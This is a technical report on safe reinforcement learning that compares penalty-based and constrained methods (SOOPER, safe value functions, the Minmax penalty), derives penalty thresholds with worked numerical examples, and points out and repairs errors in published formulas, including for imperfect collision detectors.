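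Their model gives a prediction and an uncertainty, σ, for every state and action. The agent treats as plausible any dynamics that stay within β × σ of the predictions. The model is calibrated if, with probability at least 1−δ, the true dynamics lie within these bounds for all states and actions in every episode. This is weaker than the definition used by Thomas and colleagues, which allows no exceptions, and it leaves room for random noise in the outcomes. To derive suitable bounds, Wendl and colleagues assume that the dynamics are smooth and that the designer knows a limit on their complexity. Their program uses neural networks instead and takes the disagreement among them as σ, which they found reliable but for which the proof doesn't hold. (*Certifiable Safe Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Control-Affine Dynamics Approximation* (2026) uses another technique, adaptive conformal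 prediction, to allow for model error in its safety constraint.)

The fallback policy must stay within the budget under all dynamics that are plausible before training starts. A designer might train it on recorded data or in a simulator whose error has a known limit.

Before each action, the agent adds the cost incurred so far in the episode to a discounted, pessimistic estimate of the cost still to come if it takes the proposed action and then follows the fallback policy. If the total is below the budget d, it takes the action. Otherwise the fallback policy takes over, and in the proof it keeps control until the episode ends. For example, suppose d is 1, γ is 0.99 and the agent has incurred a cost of 0.3 after ten steps. If the estimate for the next action is 0.6, the total is 0.3 + 0.99¹⁰ × 0.6 ≈ 0.84, so the agent takes the action. If the estimate is 0.9, the total is about 1.11, so the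 fallback policy takes over.

The rule works because the agent acts only if switching to the fallback policy afterwards would still keep the expected cost within the budget. When a later check fails, the agent can therefore switch and keep the expected cost within the budget. Switching at the start of an episode is assumed to meet the budget too.

Finding the worst plausible dynamics exactly is intractable, so Wendl and colleagues simulate the model's central prediction and add a penalty proportional to σ to the predicted cost at each step. They prove that if the penalty is large enough, the resulting estimate is at least the worst-case cost. The penalty they derive contains the factor γ/(1−γ), which is 99 when γ is 0.99, so even slight uncertainty can trigger the fallback policy. In their experiments, larger penalties kept the agent within the budget more consistently but lowered returns.

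With probability at least 1−δ, the expected discounted cost then stays within the budget in every episode, including the first. A single episode can still exceed the budget, because the limit applies only to the expectation. Discounting also gives late accidents little weight. With γ = 0.99, a collision with a cost of 1 at step 500 adds less than 0.007 to the total. A designer can't solve these problems by setting the budget to zero, because costs and uncertainty penalties are never negative. The total could then never fall below the budget, and the fallback policy would control every step.

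To improve on the fallback policy, the agent practises in a simulation that ends wherever the real agent would have to switch to that policy. The final reward is a pessimistic estimate of what the fallback policy would go on to earn, so switching is worthwhile only if the agent cannot safely do better. Wendl and colleagues say that earlier work, including that of Thomas and colleagues, treats the final reward as a hyperparameter that somebody has to choose. This is a little unfair to Thomas and colleagues, who calculate C from a formula and have to choose the horizon instead. The agent also earns a bonus for visiting uncertain states in the simulation, so it gathers data that make the model less uncertain. Wendl and colleagues prove that the agent's total shortfall against the best policy within the budget grows more slowly than the number of episodes, if the dynamics are simple enough to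 learn.

In five simulated tasks, they trained the fallback policy on slightly wrong dynamics and then let the agent learn on the correct ones. SOOPER was the only method that stayed within the cost limit on all five, and its returns were at least as high as those of any rival that stayed within the limit on a given task. It also stayed within the limit on a pole-balancing task with camera images, and when they added random noise of up to an eighth of the action range to every action.

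They then trained it on a real race car that makes 60 decisions a second and has to reach a goal behind three tyres. Over five runs, the agent earned roughly twice the return of its fallback policy and stayed within the limit throughout. The cost of hitting a tyre was the car's kinetic energy, so a gentle bump had a low cost. The result therefore shows that the agent limited the damage from collisions, a weaker requirement than avoiding every collision.

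### What each method must know in advance

| | Theorem 3.1 | SMBPO | SOOPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe outcomes | A rule that labels every state | A rule that labels real and imagined states | A cost for each step and a budget |
| Dynamics | Deterministic, with a calibrated model | Nothing, but it collects data by acting at random | Limits on complexity, and an initial model with valid error bounds |
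| Horizon | An upper bound on H\* | A guess (10 steps) | Nothing |
| Safe policy before training | Not needed | Not needed | Required |
| Guarantee | A safe action wherever the condition holds | None | Expected cost within the budget in every episode, with probability at least 1−δ |

The safe policy is the most demanding entry. Braking may be enough for a car on an empty track, but a policy that reliably keeps a walking robot upright is much of what the designer wanted to learn. A crude fallback policy can also slow learning. In a navigation task, Wendl and colleagues compared a fallback policy trained on an easier version of the task with a hand-written braking rule. The agent stayed within the budget with both, but learned more slowly with the braking rule.

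Some prior knowledge of this kind seems unavoidable. Vignola and colleagues point out that nobody can certify a policy as safe without assumptions about the unknown dynamics. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) finds that safe model-based methods generally need a rough model, a set of states known to be safe and a backup controller, and that their guarantees hold only with high probability. SMBPO requires less prior knowledge because its guarantees are weaker.

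Thomas and colleagues set out to guarantee that the agent never enters a particular state. Neither Wendl and colleagues nor Vignola and colleagues provide this guarantee, and both leave constraints on individual states to future work.

SOOPER doesn't need a rule for labelling imagined states, because its program learns to predict costs from the ones it observes. Wendl and colleagues sketch how to extend the proof to this case by adding a margin for uncertainty to each predicted cost. The observed costs still have to be right, because if the detector misses a collision, the running total doesn't rise and the agent treats budget it has already used as still available.

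## Safe value functions: when a penalty is equivalent to a constraint

Lemma 3.1 gives a penalty that keeps an optimal agent safe, but the agent might still do its task worse than another safe agent would. Massiani and colleagues prove that this does not happen in a deterministic system if the penalty is above a finite threshold. The penalised agent then behaves exactly as if the designer had forbidden violations and chosen the best remaining policy.

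### The viability kernel

The viability kernel is the set of states from which the agent can avoid violations forever. It consists of the states called safe so far and excludes both violations and irrecoverable states.

Massiani and colleagues use a one-off penalty, p. When the agent reaches a violation, it receives that state's ordinary reward minus p, and nothing afterwards. V_p(s) is the best return from state s with this penalty, and V(s) is the best return from s among policies that never leave the kernel. V_p is a safe value function if every policy that attains it avoids violations and achieves a return of V(s) from every state s in the kernel. The condition must hold for every such policy because a learning algorithm may return any of them.

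They then look for a condition that makes V_p safe. In continuous time it is enough that the best state outside the kernel is worth less than the worst state inside it. In discrete time the action also earns a reward on the step itself, so the condition becomes

r_out + γ × (highest V_p outside) < r_in + γ × (lowest V inside).

Here r_out is the highest reward for any action that doesn't lead into the kernel, and r_in is the lowest reward for any action that does.

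The penalty works because any policy that leaves the kernel can be improved. A second policy can copy it up to the last state inside the kernel, then take an action that stays inside and act as well as possible from there. Both policies receive the same rewards up to that state, and the condition gives the second a higher return from then on. All optimal policies are therefore safe. Safe policies never incur the penalty p, so it doesn't change their returns or their order, and the best of them is also the best policy under a hard constraint.

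The same argument shows why a larger penalty does no harm in theory. Raising p lowers the values outside the kernel without limit and leaves the values inside unchanged.

### The threshold p\*

Massiani and colleagues also assume a limit on the time from an irrecoverable state to a violation. They call it T_f, and it is the same quantity as H\* in Lemma 3.1. If R is the highest reward available outside the kernel, the agent can collect R at most T_f + 1 times there, counting the violation itself, and V_p outside is at most

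R × (1 − γ^(T_f+1))/(1−γ) − p × γ^T_f.

Putting this bound into the condition and solving for p gives Theorem 2: V_p is safe for every p above

p\* = [R × (1 − γ^(T_f+1))/(1−γ) + (r_out − r_in)/γ − V_min] / γ^T_f,

where V_min is the lowest value of V in the kernel.

If rewards lie between 0 and 1, γ = 0.99, T_f = 10, and V_min takes its worst-case value of 0, the bracket is 10.466 + 1.010 = 11.476. Dividing by 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.904 gives p\* ≈ 12.69.

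The published formula of Thomas and colleagues gave 10.57 for the same numbers, so the two results differ by 2.12. About 1.12 of this comes from the missing step in Lemma 3.1. Massiani and colleagues count T_f from the first state outside the kernel and add the reward for the action that led there, so their formula already includes that step. With the corrected exponent, Lemma 3.1 gives 11.69. The remaining difference of 1 is the reward that the agent collects in the violating state, which Thomas and colleagues replace with −C. If rewards run from −1 to 0 instead, that last reward is at most 0, and both calculations give 111.7.

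The formula must be changed when every reward outside the kernel is negative. Its first term assumes that the agent stays outside as long as it can, but an agent that is losing reward may prefer to end the run quickly. Suppose staying safe earns −0.5 per step, or −50 in total, and every other step earns −1. For γ = 0.99 and T_f = 10, the formula gives p\* ≈ 43.2. But if the agent can also reach a violation in a single step, that route has a return of −45.6 under a penalty of 44, which is higher than −50. Replacing the first term with R alone, for the one reward that the agent cannot avoid, raises the threshold to 53.6 and restores the guarantee.

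### Rewards that make safety expensive

The threshold depends on how the designer specifies the reward. Massiani and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated satellite that must neither crash nor drift out of radio range, using γ = 0.6. If the satellite receives a reward of 1 for resting at its target distance and 0 otherwise, any positive penalty is enough, because no unsafe route earns any reward. If it is instead rewarded for being near the target at any speed, it can collect reward as it passes the target on its way to a violation, and the threshold is 111. The threshold is 136 for a reward that penalizes high speed and thruster use, because from some safe states the satellite must then take negative rewards before it can recover.

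In another of their examples, a robot drives along a shelf of length 1 at a speed of 0.2. It earns −1 per unit of time until it reaches the far end, and +1 while falling off the near edge, which takes one unit of time. (The reward is perverse on purpose.) The effective time horizon τ enters the threshold in two ways:

| τ | Smallest sufficient penalty |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 59.2 |
| 0.5 | 6.9 |
| 1.5 | 4.2 |
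| 10 | 5.4 |

A penalty that arrives after the fall has little effect on a robot that discounts future rewards heavily. With very little discounting, the unrewarding drive along the shelf counts almost in full, so falling becomes the better option again.

Penalising the mistake earlier helps more than tuning τ. At τ = 1, the threshold penalty for hitting the floor is 4.42. It drops to 0.99 if the designer ends the run when the robot crosses the edge. Massiani and colleagues advise that if one bad state leads inevitably to another, the designer should penalise the first. This requires a detector for the earlier state, which is usually harder to recognise.

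A safe value function can itself act as such a detector. When the condition holds, the agent can recover the kernel by comparing values with a cut-off, so it needs labels only on the violations to learn which states are irrecoverable. In the satellite example with the simplest reward and a penalty of 1, however, the cut-off must lie in a gap only 0.0054 wide, and a learned value function with a larger error could put states on the wrong side. A larger penalty widens the gap, but also the range of values that a network has to fit.

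Function approximation also weakens the claim about large penalties. The proof assumes that values inside the kernel are independent of values outside it, but a neural network represents both with the same parameters. Massiani and colleagues leave open whether any finite penalty guarantees safety in that case. *CSPO* (2026), which proposes a method for constrained problems, lists noisier gradient estimates among the practical drawbacks of large penalties.

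### When the time to a violation has no upper limit

Theorem 2 requires a finite T_f, which many standard models in control theory don't have. These models use continuous time and Lipschitz dynamics, so the rate of change cannot jump between neighbouring states, and two runs that start close together separate only gradually. If one run starts on the edge of the kernel and stays there forever, another that starts just outside will remain near it for a long time.

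An unstable system with one variable shows the problem. Let x be how far a pole leans, and let it change at the rate x + u, where the correction u is between −1 and 1. A violation occurs at x = 2. At x = 1, the strongest correction just holds the pole still. From x = 1 + d, the pole keeps falling even under that correction. Its distance past x = 1 grows as d × e^t, so the violation comes after a time of ln(1/d). This time is 4.6 for d = 0.01 and 13.8 for d = 0.000001, and it grows without limit as d shrinks. With τ = 1, discounting reduces the penalty p to p × d at the starting state. However large p is, some irrecoverable states are so close to x = 1 that the penalty hardly lowers their value.

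The proof therefore doesn't apply to such systems, though a finite penalty may still work in them, because the condition on values is sufficient but not necessary. Massiani and colleagues describe finding a finer condition for continuous value functions as an open question.

Massiani and colleagues reply that the models are wrong about the edge, even where they are good enough for control. A common model of a walking robot implies that some states lead to a fall only after infinitely many steps. But in numerical studies of this and similar models, a robot that can avoid falling can always stop within two steps, and Massiani and colleagues report the same in practice with real robots. Their other example is the honeybee, which slows down as it approaches a surface. The equations for its approach imply that it never arrives, but it lands because it sticks out its legs.

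The reply makes a finite T_f plausible for real machines but doesn't give its value, and the threshold grows exponentially with T_f. Dividing the states into a grid, as Massiani and colleagues do for the satellite, makes T_f finite, but the result may then depend on the grid. In the pole example, a grid with spacing d would put the nearest irrecoverable state about d from the edge, and at τ = 1 a grid ten times finer would need a penalty roughly ten times as large.

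A different kind of penalty gives a weaker result under smooth dynamics. *Penalty-Uniform Localization for State-Constrained Policy Iteration* (Kim, Jang and Kim, 2026) studies a penalty that applies continuously while the agent is outside the permitted region. The penalty is proportional to the agent's distance from the region (up to a cap) and to a weight 1/ε. The paper assumes that from any point on the boundary some action leads back inside, so leaving the region need not be permanent. As the weight grows, the best achievable value approaches the value under a strict constraint. At any finite weight, though, the agent may still leave the region, because a brief and shallow excursion incurs only a small penalty. A nearly correct value therefore doesn't guarantee that the agent avoids the states the designer has declared unsafe.

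### When some risk is allowed

So far the designer has permitted no violations. Massiani and colleagues use a small example to show that the equivalence fails if the designer tolerates some risk. An agent can stay where it is and earn 0, or take a risky action that earns 1 and leads to a violation on the next step. With γ = 0.1, that violation has a discounted risk of 0.1, which is above the 0.01 the designer allows.

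Let θ be the probability of the risky action. The discounted risk is 0.1 × θ, so the best permitted policy has θ = 0.1 and gambles one time in ten. With a penalty p, the agent's expected return is proportional to

θ × (1 − 0.1 × p).

- For p below 10, the return rises with θ, and the agent always takes the risky action.
- For p above 10, the return falls with θ, and the agent never takes it.
- At p = 10, every θ gives a return of 0, and the agent has no reason to prefer 0.1 to any other value.

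No penalty singles out the right policy. At p = 10 the correct policy is among the optimal ones, but so is one with ten times the permitted risk. (The calculation counts only the first choice. If an agent that stays put chooses again at every step, the permitted θ is 1/11, and the three cases are unchanged.)

This is compatible with strong duality, which says that at some penalty the penalised problem has the same optimal value as the constrained one, once the designer adds back the penalty times the permitted risk. Here that value is 0 + 10 × 0.01 = 0.1, which is what the best permitted policy earns. Strong duality does not determine which policy an algorithm will find.

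This is because a constrained problem may require a random policy, whereas a problem with a single reward always has a deterministic optimal policy. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives an example that doesn't involve accidents. An agent moves between a base and two regions, must spend at least a third of its time in each region, and should otherwise be at the base. Choosing between the two available moves with equal probability solves the problem, but no fixed weighting of the three rewards can ensure that an agent learns this policy.

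Adjusting the weights during training, as the usual algorithms for constrained problems do, doesn't solve the problem either. The agent's behavior can alternate between extremes as the weights change. Its long-run averages meet the requirements, but the policy it has when training stops may not. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues therefore let the agent observe the current weights and keep updating them after deployment. This works well for requirements on time spent in regions, but for collisions it would mean alternating between periods of too much risk and periods of too little.

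A limit of zero avoids these problems. *ReLOAD* (2023), a study of algorithms for constrained problems, notes that a single reward can come close to the constrained solution when a limit is near the lowest or highest achievable value, and zero is the lowest possible risk. In Massiani and colleagues' terms, the task becomes an ordinary unconstrained problem restricted to the states in the kernel. This argument requires a nonempty kernel, but the kernel may well be empty in a random environment.

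### Agents that act partly at random

Many popular algorithms produce random policies even when the task doesn't require them, because they add a bonus for entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the agent's choices are. Entropy is 0 if the agent always picks the same action and ln n if it picks evenly among n actions. The agent maximises its return plus α times its discounted entropy, where α is called the temperature. Thomas and colleagues' algorithm, SMBPO, builds on a method of this type.

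The optimal policy then picks each action with a probability proportional to e^(q/α), where q is the action's value including future entropy. This probability is never zero, so the policy has some chance of picking any unsafe action, however large the penalty. *Viability of Future Actions* (Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues, 2025) replaces exact safety with δ-safety, which requires the agent to pick each unsafe action with a probability of at most δ in every state of the kernel.

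They prove that for any positive δ and α there is a finite threshold above which the penalised policy is δ-safe. A high enough penalty also brings the policy's action probabilities as close as desired to those of the best policy under a strict ban. The proof relies on the fact that an unsafe action has a probability of at most δ if its value is at least α × ln(1/δ) below that of some safe action. At α = 1, that gap is 4.6 for a δ of 1% and 13.8 for a δ of one in a million. The penalty has to be large enough to create this gap after discounting. If it arrives 11 steps after the decision and γ is 0.99, making unsafe actions ten times rarer adds about 2.6 × α to the sufficient penalty. A modest increase in the penalty can therefore make the policy much safer, but the penalty needed grows with the temperature α, and any fixed penalty becomes too small if α is high enough.

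Even a small δ leaves a risk at each step, and that risk accumulates. If an agent spends 1,000 steps in states that each have one unsafe action, and picks that action with probability 0.001 each time, it has a 63% chance of picking an unsafe action at least once. For deployment, Massiani and colleagues suggest running the mode of the policy, which always takes the most probable action. If δ is small enough, the mode never picks an unsafe action, so it is exactly safe.

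Entropy may even help, because it tends to keep a safe agent away from the edge of the kernel. Few actions are safe there, so the agent can vary its choices less and earns a smaller bonus. In a grid world with a cliff between the start and the goal, agents with higher temperatures took a wider detour, which leaves more room for error if the motors later execute commands inaccurately.

Massiani and colleagues tested this on the one-legged Hopper and on a pendulum that must not tip beyond 90 degrees but whose reward encourages leaning too far. At each temperature, they trained 25 agents without noise, then added random disturbances to the mode policy's actions and counted the episodes without a violation. Actions range from −2 to 2 for the pendulum and from −1 to 1 for the Hopper.

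| Task and largest disturbance | α = 0.1 | α = 0.5 | α = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, 1.0 | 16% | 100% | 100% |
| Pendulum, 2.0 | 0% | 42% | 61% |
| Hopper, none | 93% | 100% | 89% |
| Hopper, 0.5 | 31% | 54% | 83% |
| Hopper, 1.0 | 0% | 14% | 48% |

The gain in robustness is large, particularly for the pendulum, but the evidence for it is experimental, since the theorem covers only the penalty. However, returns fell as the temperature rose, and some of the Hopper agents trained at high temperatures learned to stand still.

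Without any disturbance, the Hopper's mode policy fell in 11% of episodes at temperature α = 1.0, although the mode of an optimal policy should never fall if the penalty is large enough. The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions, which the Hopper doesn't have, and the trained networks were probably not optimal. The penalty, which the paper gives as 500 in the text and 300 in the table of settings, may also have been too small for that temperature. Nobody had calculated the threshold penalty for this robot, so the experiment doesn't show which of these explains the falls.

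## Penalties when outcomes are partly random

The thresholds so far assume that an action in a given state always has the same result, which isn't true on an icy road. A careful driver may skid into the pedestrian and a reckless one may miss them, so both risk receiving −C. Raising C therefore makes careful driving less attractive too, and it helps only if it reduces the appeal of reckless driving more.

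### Sorting actions by risk

Thomas and colleagues outline an extension to random outcomes in an appendix and leave the experiments to future work. They define an action's least risk as the probability that a violation ever occurs if the agent takes the action and then does everything it can to avoid one. For a chosen probability p, an action is p-irrecoverable if its least risk is p or more, and p-safe otherwise. Suppose braking on the ice leaves a 2% risk of a collision and keeping speed leaves 40%. With p = 0.1, braking is p-safe and keeping speed is p-irrecoverable, even though the car could still avoid a collision 60% of the time.

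They also assume that there are numbers H and q such that, after any p-irrecoverable action, a violation occurs within H steps with probability at least q, whatever actions follow. The H steps include the p-irrecoverable action itself, so this version does not have the missing step of Lemma 3.1.

The assumption about action sequences is too weak for the proof, because an agent can react to what it sees. Suppose an action causes a crash 10% of the time and otherwise makes the car slide left or right with equal probability, and the agent must then steer correctly to avoid a crash. Any sequence of actions fixed in advance steers incorrectly in half of the slides, so it crashes with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55. An agent that sees the slide and steers correctly crashes with probability 0.1. The assumption as written allows q = 0.55, but the optimal policy in the proof can react to what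 it sees. The assumption has to hold for every policy, which makes q at most 0.1 in this example.

### A denominator with the wrong sign

The proof again compares the best return that can follow an unsafe action with the worst return that can follow a safe one. All returns in this derivation omit the common factor 1/(1−γ).

After a p-irrecoverable action, the agent enters a violation within H steps with probability at least q. Its return is then at most r_max − (r_max + C) × γ^H, as in the deterministic case. Otherwise its return is at most r_max. The average of the two is at most

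r_max − qγ^H × (r_max + C).

(Thomas and colleagues reach this bound by treating two cases separately, which gives them a second condition on C. Averaging directly makes the second condition unnecessary.)

After a p-safe action, the agent can keep the probability of a violation below p. In the worst case the penalty starts at once, and otherwise the agent earns at least r_min per step, so the return is at least

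−pC + (1 − p) × r_min.

Thomas and colleagues assume here that C is at least 0, but this step requires C to be at least −r_min, so that the reward for a violation is no higher than the lowest ordinary reward.

The second bound must exceed the first. Collecting the terms with C gives

C × (qγ^H − p) > r_max × (1 − qγ^H) − (1 − p) × r_min.

Thomas and colleagues then divide by qγ^H − p to get a threshold for C. But they have also noted that q cannot exceed p. If so, qγ^H is smaller than p and the bracket on the left is negative. The right side is at least zero when r_max is non-negative, so no penalty satisfies the inequality. They should also have reversed the inequality sign when dividing by a negative number.

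The published threshold still produces a number, which is worse than producing none because the number can be too low to deter the agent. For example, with rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.99, H = 10 and p = q = 0.1, the faulty expression equals −95 and the second condition gives 1.24. The published rule takes the larger, so it recommends any C above 1.24. Suppose the agent can choose between a risk-free action that earns 0 forever and a risky one that earns 1 at every step, with a 10% chance of a violation after ten steps and no danger after that. At C = 1.25, the risky action has a return of about 80 out of a possible 100, so the optimal policy takes it. C would have to exceed 10.06 to deter the agent.

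The remark that q cannot exceed p holds only if some action has a least risk of exactly p, or very close to it. If every action on the icy road has a risk of at most 2% or at least 40%, then q could be 0.35 even with p = 0.1. With the same γ and H, the denominator is then positive, and the published threshold of 3.16 is valid.

### The repair

The gap between acceptable and unacceptable risks can be made an explicit requirement. Call an action acceptable if its least risk is at most p0, where p0 is smaller than qγ^H, and keep the old definition of a p-irrecoverable action. Putting p0 in place of p in the bound for the safe action gives a positive denominator and the threshold

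C > [r_max × (1 − qγ^H) − (1 − p0) × r_min] / (qγ^H − p0).

Adding r_min to both sides puts this in the same form as the deterministic condition:

C + r_min > (r_max − r_min) × (1 − qγ^H)/(qγ^H − p0).

The right side is never negative, so any C above the threshold is at least −r_min, which the bound for the safe action requires. With q = 1 and p0 = 0, the condition becomes the corrected Lemma 3.1. Honari and colleagues build on that lemma and stay within this special case by assuming that violations do not depend on chance.

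In any state that offers an acceptable action, an optimal policy then avoids every p-irrecoverable one. The margin, qγ^H − p0, determines how large the penalty has to be. For rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.99, H = 10 and q = 0.5, qγ^H is 0.452:

| Risk of acceptable actions, p0 | Margin | C must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.452 | 1.21 |
| 0.1 | 0.352 | 1.56 |
| 0.3 | 0.152 | 3.60 |
| 0.4 | 0.052 | 10.5 |
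| 0.45 | 0.002 | 250 |
| 0.46 | negative | no threshold |

An imperfect detector narrows the same margin, since missed violations act like a lower q and false alarms like a higher p0.

The horizon matters more when outcomes are partly random. In a deterministic system, a longer horizon requires a larger penalty, but a sufficient penalty always exists. With randomness, γ^H shrinks the margin as the horizon grows, and once the margin reaches zero, no penalty is sufficient. If q is 0.5, p0 is 0.1 and γ is 0.99, this happens at a horizon of about 160 steps. Raising γ to 0.999 increases the limit to about 1,600 steps.

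Tighter bounds would not remove this limit. Suppose one action carries a 10% risk of a violation on the next step, another carries a 50% risk of a violation 200 steps later, and both earn 1 per step until then. At γ = 0.99, the discounted risks are 0.99 × 0.1 = 0.099 for the first action and 0.99²⁰⁰ × 0.5 = 0.067 for the second. The agent therefore prefers the second action, even though it is five times as likely to cause a violation, and a larger C strengthens that preference.

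The repaired condition is stricter than necessary because p0 gives a violation the same weight however late it occurs. A robot with a 0.1% chance of falling at every step, forever, therefore has a p0 of 1. The derivation also works if p0 stands for the discounted risk, the expected value of γ^k for a violation after k steps. This robot's discounted risk is 0.09, so with q = 0.5 and H = 10, a C above 1.51 is enough.

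The guarantee covers single decisions, so small risks can still add up over many of them. Suppose the unacceptable actions have at least a 10% chance of causing a violation on the next step, and the agent can always earn 0 without risk. With rewards up to 1 and γ = 0.99, the threshold for C is 9.1. If C is 9.2 and the agent can earn 1 per step by taking a 0.1% risk per step, the expected penalty is 0.99 × 0.001 × 920 = 0.91, so the agent takes the risk at every step. Each decision is p-safe because the agent could stop taking the risk afterwards, but it never does, and it has a 99% chance of a violation within 5,000 steps. A larger C would deter the agent from taking this risk, but not a sufficiently smaller one.

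### The Minmax penalty

Nangue Tasse and colleagues set a stricter goal in ROSARL. They want an optimal policy for their undiscounted tasks to have the lowest achievable probability of ending in an unsafe state, whatever the task rewards are. They illustrate the difficulty by computing the optimal policy for a short chain of states under different penalties. If the penalty is too small, the optimal policy may be unsafe.

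Their 2023 formula depends on two properties of the environment. The diameter is D, the longest time to finish, as in the deterministic case but now in expectation. The controllability, κ, is the smallest difference between two policies in their probability of ending in an unsafe state. The Minmax penalty is a one-off penalty of

(R_max − R_min) × D/κ,

where R_min and R_max are the lowest and highest task rewards.

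A short argument explains the formula. Compare an optimal policy with the safest policy, under a penalty P. The optimal policy can collect at most (R_max − R_min) × D more in ordinary rewards. In return it pays, on average, P times its additional risk. It would not be optimal if the payment were larger than the gain, so

additional risk ≤ (R_max − R_min) × D/P.

If P is above the Minmax penalty, the additional risk is below κ. Any two policies with different risks differ in risk by at least κ, so the additional risk must be zero.

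Unlike the condition on single decisions, this inequality limits the risk of the whole policy. Here κ serves as the margin, but ROSARL counts every difference in risk as unacceptable, however small. If the two safest routes have risks of 10% and 10.01%, κ is at most 0.0001 and the penalty must be at least 10,000 times the reward range times D. A designer who can accept an additional risk of 1% can replace κ with 0.01. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a D of 50, a penalty of 5,000 is then enough.

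### Where the theorem fails

Taken literally, the definition makes κ zero whenever two different policies are equally safe, which is the normal case. For example, detours to the left and right of a pool of lava may have exactly the same risk, and the formula then divides by zero. Policies that choose at random add to the problem, because mixing a safe route with a risky one in slightly different proportions gives arbitrarily small differences in risk.

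Both problems are easy to fix. A task with finitely many states and actions has finitely many policies that always choose the same action in the same state, and the argument needs to compare only those. Let κ be the smallest nonzero difference in risk between any two of them. If the only routes are two detours with a risk of 5% each and a shortcut with a risk of 25%, κ is 0.2. With a D of 20 and rewards between 0 and 1, the penalty is 20/0.2 = 100. The proof still works because an optimal policy less safe than the safest one would have a risk at least κ higher.

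The argument also works only if 0 lies within the reward range, which the theorem doesn't require. Suppose every step gives a reward of −1, the lava is one step away and the goal is ten steps away. The highest and lowest rewards are equal, so the range is zero and the formula allows any positive penalty. But if the penalty is 5, so that entering the lava gives −5 instead of −1, the agent totals −5 by entering the lava and −10 by walking to the goal, so it does better by entering the lava. Extending the range used in the formula to include 0 fixes this.

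The theorem's second part cannot be repaired in the same way. According to it, a penalty below the formula's value makes every optimal policy unsafe, again for all task rewards. This is false when the safe route already earns the highest reward. Suppose the reward is 1 at the goal and 0 for every other step, and the penalty for lava is 0.5. The formula requires a penalty of at least 1, because D is at least 1 and κ is at most 1. Yet the optimal policy still goes to the goal, as it would with no penalty.

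A 2024 poster by Nangue Tasse and colleagues drops this second claim. It redefines the Minmax penalty as the smallest penalty that makes optimal policies safe regardless of the task rewards, and uses diameter and controllability only for upper and lower bounds. By this definition, any smaller penalty fails for some task, which is consistent with the example. The poster also states that estimating the penalty accurately is NP-hard, so a method that is fast for every environment is unlikely to exist. It does not mention equally safe policies.

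In *The Oversight Game*, Overman and Bayati (2025) study agents that can defer to a human. They also require a further condition for a large penalty to recover the safe policy with the least human oversight.

### Learning the penalty from experience

Nobody knows D and κ for a walking robot, so the practical algorithm replaces them with an estimate that the agent updates as it learns. *An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL* (Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues, 2026) describes the algorithm's simplest form. The agent tracks the lowest and highest values it has estimated for any state and uses the difference as the penalty for an unsafe transition. The method works with any reinforcement learning algorithm and adds no settings to tune. The paper's abstract doesn't mention diameter or controllability.

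The penalty is set to the difference between the best and worst state values, which is a reasonable first guess at how much an agent could gain by misbehaving, but changing the penalty also changes those values. On the toy road, a car at speed 2 with a gap of 1 hits the pedestrian on the next step whatever it does, so the exact value of that state is −P. If the best state is worth 10, the rule sets the next penalty at P + 10, which lowers the worst value again. With exact estimates, the penalty would grow forever. In an environment without such traps, it settles. If the agent can limit the risk in the worst state to a probability m, and earns nothing there otherwise, the penalty settles at the best value divided by 1 − m, which is twice the best value when m = 0.5.

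This feedback may help explain a result from the lava grid world. Nangue Tasse and colleagues varied the probability that the agent slips from 0 to 0.5. Without slipping, the agent learned a fairly small penalty and reached the goal consistently. With more slipping, it learned a larger penalty and took longer routes away from the lava. Its failure rate still rose, because it started right next to the lava and no policy could remove that risk. A growing penalty therefore does not prove that the agent is safe, since the penalty can grow because the environment has become more dangerous.

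They also tested the method in Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks. The robot had to reach a goal without touching any hazards, and a collision ended the episode. They compared the method with the same learning algorithm without the learned penalty, and with two methods for constrained problems whose cost limit they set to zero. Earlier studies often allowed a cost of 25, which is hard to reconcile with avoiding collisions. All three alternatives earned high returns but kept colliding, which cut their episodes short. The learned penalty greatly reduced the failure rate. It also lowered the returns, because the task rewarded the robot for moving towards the goal and a detour earned less.

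On a simpler task with a single pillar, random noise in the robot's actions had little effect on failures or returns. Nangue Tasse and colleagues suggest that the layout was simple enough for the learned penalty to work despite the noise. These experiments support the estimate as a practical rule, but they don't test the theorem. The agent never computes D or κ, and a trained network may not be optimal.

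The method also treats all unsafe states as equally bad. Nangue Tasse and colleagues point out that breaking a vase is less serious than hitting a baby, and propose scaling the penalty by severity. But under their inequality, making the penalty for breaking the vase a tenth as large makes the limit on the additional risk of breaking it ten times as high, so the designer also has to decide how much additional risk to allow for each kind of accident.

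## A worked example with missed violations and false alarms

The margin formula for random outcomes also applies to a faulty detector if q is the detection rate, because a missed violation leaves the agent's return the same as if no violation had occurred. Thomas and colleagues do not consider this case, so the thresholds below are this report's own calculations, based on their proof.

This example returns to the car approaching the pedestrian, with its speed rescaled so that rewards range from 0 to 1, and with γ = 0.99. The time steps are shorter than before, so H is 10, counting the mistaken action as the first step. Returns below omit the common factor 1/(1−γ) = 100 unless described as full returns.

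### Missed collisions

Suppose the detector flags a collision with probability q. If it does, the car has collected at most ten rewards of 1 and then receives −C forever, for a return of 1 − (1 + C) × γ^H. If it doesn't, the car drives on and can earn 1 at every step, for a return of 1. The average is

1 − qγ^H × (1 + C).

A careful car earns at least 0, so the penalty works if this average is negative:

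C > 1/(qγ^H) − 1.

With γ^H = 0.904, C must exceed 0.11 for q = 1, 1.2 for q = 0.5, 10 for q = 0.1 and 110 for q = 0.01.

Halving the detection rate from 1 to 0.5 raises the threshold elevenfold. With a perfect detector, most of the deterrent comes from the trap, which cuts off the car's later rewards. A car that escapes detection keeps those rewards, so C has to be large enough to offset them. At low detection rates the threshold is roughly proportional to 1/q.

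The calculation assumes that after one undetected collision, the car has no further risk of being flagged. If the car kept colliding, each collision could be flagged, so a smaller C would deter it.

### Late flags

As with a perfect detector, a flag that comes d steps late adds d to the horizon:

C > 1/(qγ^(H+d)) − 1.

For q = 0.5, a delay of 20 steps raises the threshold from 1.2 to 1.7, and a delay of 100 steps raises it to 5.0. At γ = 0.99, a delay of 69 steps raises the threshold as much as halving the detection rate does.

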